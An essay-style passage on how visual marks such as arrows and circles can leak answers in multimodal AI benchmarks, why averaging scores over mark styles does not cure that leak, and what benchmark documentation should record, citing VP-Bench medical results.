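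### Why averaging over styles doesn't cure a leak

In the depth task, both points have the same kind of mark, and drawing the circles in blue instead of red gives no hint about which point is closer. The changes in accuracy are therefore distortion without leakage, because the style of the marks only makes the question easier or harder for the model to read.

Feng and colleagues recommend choosing a clearly specified standard style and, where possible, averaging the results over a small set of styles. Averaging is a good way to reduce distortion. If one model does badly with squares and another with blue circles, the average depends less on either weakness. It is also harder to manipulate than a result from one style, though it isn't perfectly neutral, since someone still has to choose the styles. Each extra style also requires running the whole test again.

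Averaging scores over several mark styles doesn't correct the inflation if the marks give away the answer. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on clean images. When an arrow points to the correct option, it scores 90% with red arrows, 88% with blue ones and 92% with thick ones. The average is 90%, still 30 points above the score on clean images. The similar scores across styles might even make the result look trustworthy.

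A mark leaks the answer through its position. A designer could put an endorsing mark on each of the four options in turn and average the results, so that following the mark would no longer raise a model's score. But the average still wouldn't match the score on unmarked images. If a model follows the mark on 30% of the questions and otherwise has an accuracy of 70%, it will be right on a quarter of the first group, and its average will be 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 70% = 56.5%. This understates the model's accuracy, so it is better to leave the marks out.

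Feng and colleagues also recommend releasing clean images together with the coordinates of the marks, which makes both problems easier to handle. A short program can then draw the marks in any style just before the test. Other researchers can also move or remove the marks without an erasing tool, so the images have no traces of editing.

The paper also advises treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. That is a sensible default for readers who have only the published scores. Designers who have each model's answer to every question can do better with a paired comparison, which may show a clear difference even when the intervals overlap.

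### But people do circle things

One objection is that marked images are realistic. Xu and colleagues point out that people naturally use marks such as boxes to ask about part of an image. Someone might circle a warning light on a photograph of a dashboard and ask what it means. Doctors put arrows on figures when they teach or publish. A benchmark without any marks would not test whether models can answer questions about marked images, which people want them to do.

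Models should be able to read marks, and a test with marks is a fair way to measure this. But a driver who circles a light to ask what it means has already found the light, and a doctor who asks about a shadow marked with an arrow on a scan has already noticed the shadow. A high score on such questions is good evidence that a model can help after a person has found the relevant place, but poor evidence that it could screen unmarked scans by itself, because screening consists largely of finding that place.

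VP-Bench includes fair tests of the first kind. Its medical questions state that a mark shows the region of interest and ask the model to assess the tissue there. Even with the mark style that each model perceived best, the 28 models averaged only 37.39% on these questions, which have at most four options, compared with 93.23% on screenshots. Xu and colleagues conclude that performance depends largely on knowledge of the subject.

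Real use also differs from most benchmarks in who draws the marks. The person who put an arrow on a teaching image usually knew the diagnosis, whereas a worried patient or a junior doctor may circle something harmless and miss the tumour next to it. If every mark in a benchmark is in the right place, the score of a model that relies on marks without checking them will overstate how well it would work as an assistant. A more realistic test would use marks drawn by people who don't know the answer, or include some deliberately misplaced marks and check whether the model points out the mistake.

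The same reasoning applies to figures from journals. Designers should keep the arrows and the captions that explain them if the goal is a model that can explain published figures, but remove the arrows if the goal is a model that can read scans.

### What to document

A benchmark's documentation should let a reader work out what help the model received. It should include:

- **The claim.** State what the score measures, and whether that includes finding the evidence.
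- **The input.** List everything the model receives. If a figure shows a box that the model didn't get, mention this in the caption.
- **The marks.** Record which images have marks, who drew them, and whether the question mentions them.
- **The clean images.** Release them with the coordinates and the drawing program, or explain why this isn't possible.
- **Repairs.** Give the number of marked questions deleted, erased and kept, and describe who checked the edits.
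- **Balance.** Report how often each colour, size, label and position falls on the right answer.
- **Separate scores.** Keep unaided results, annotation-aided results and control questions apart, each with a confidence interval.
- **Settings.** Specify the style of the marks, the image resolution and the compression.
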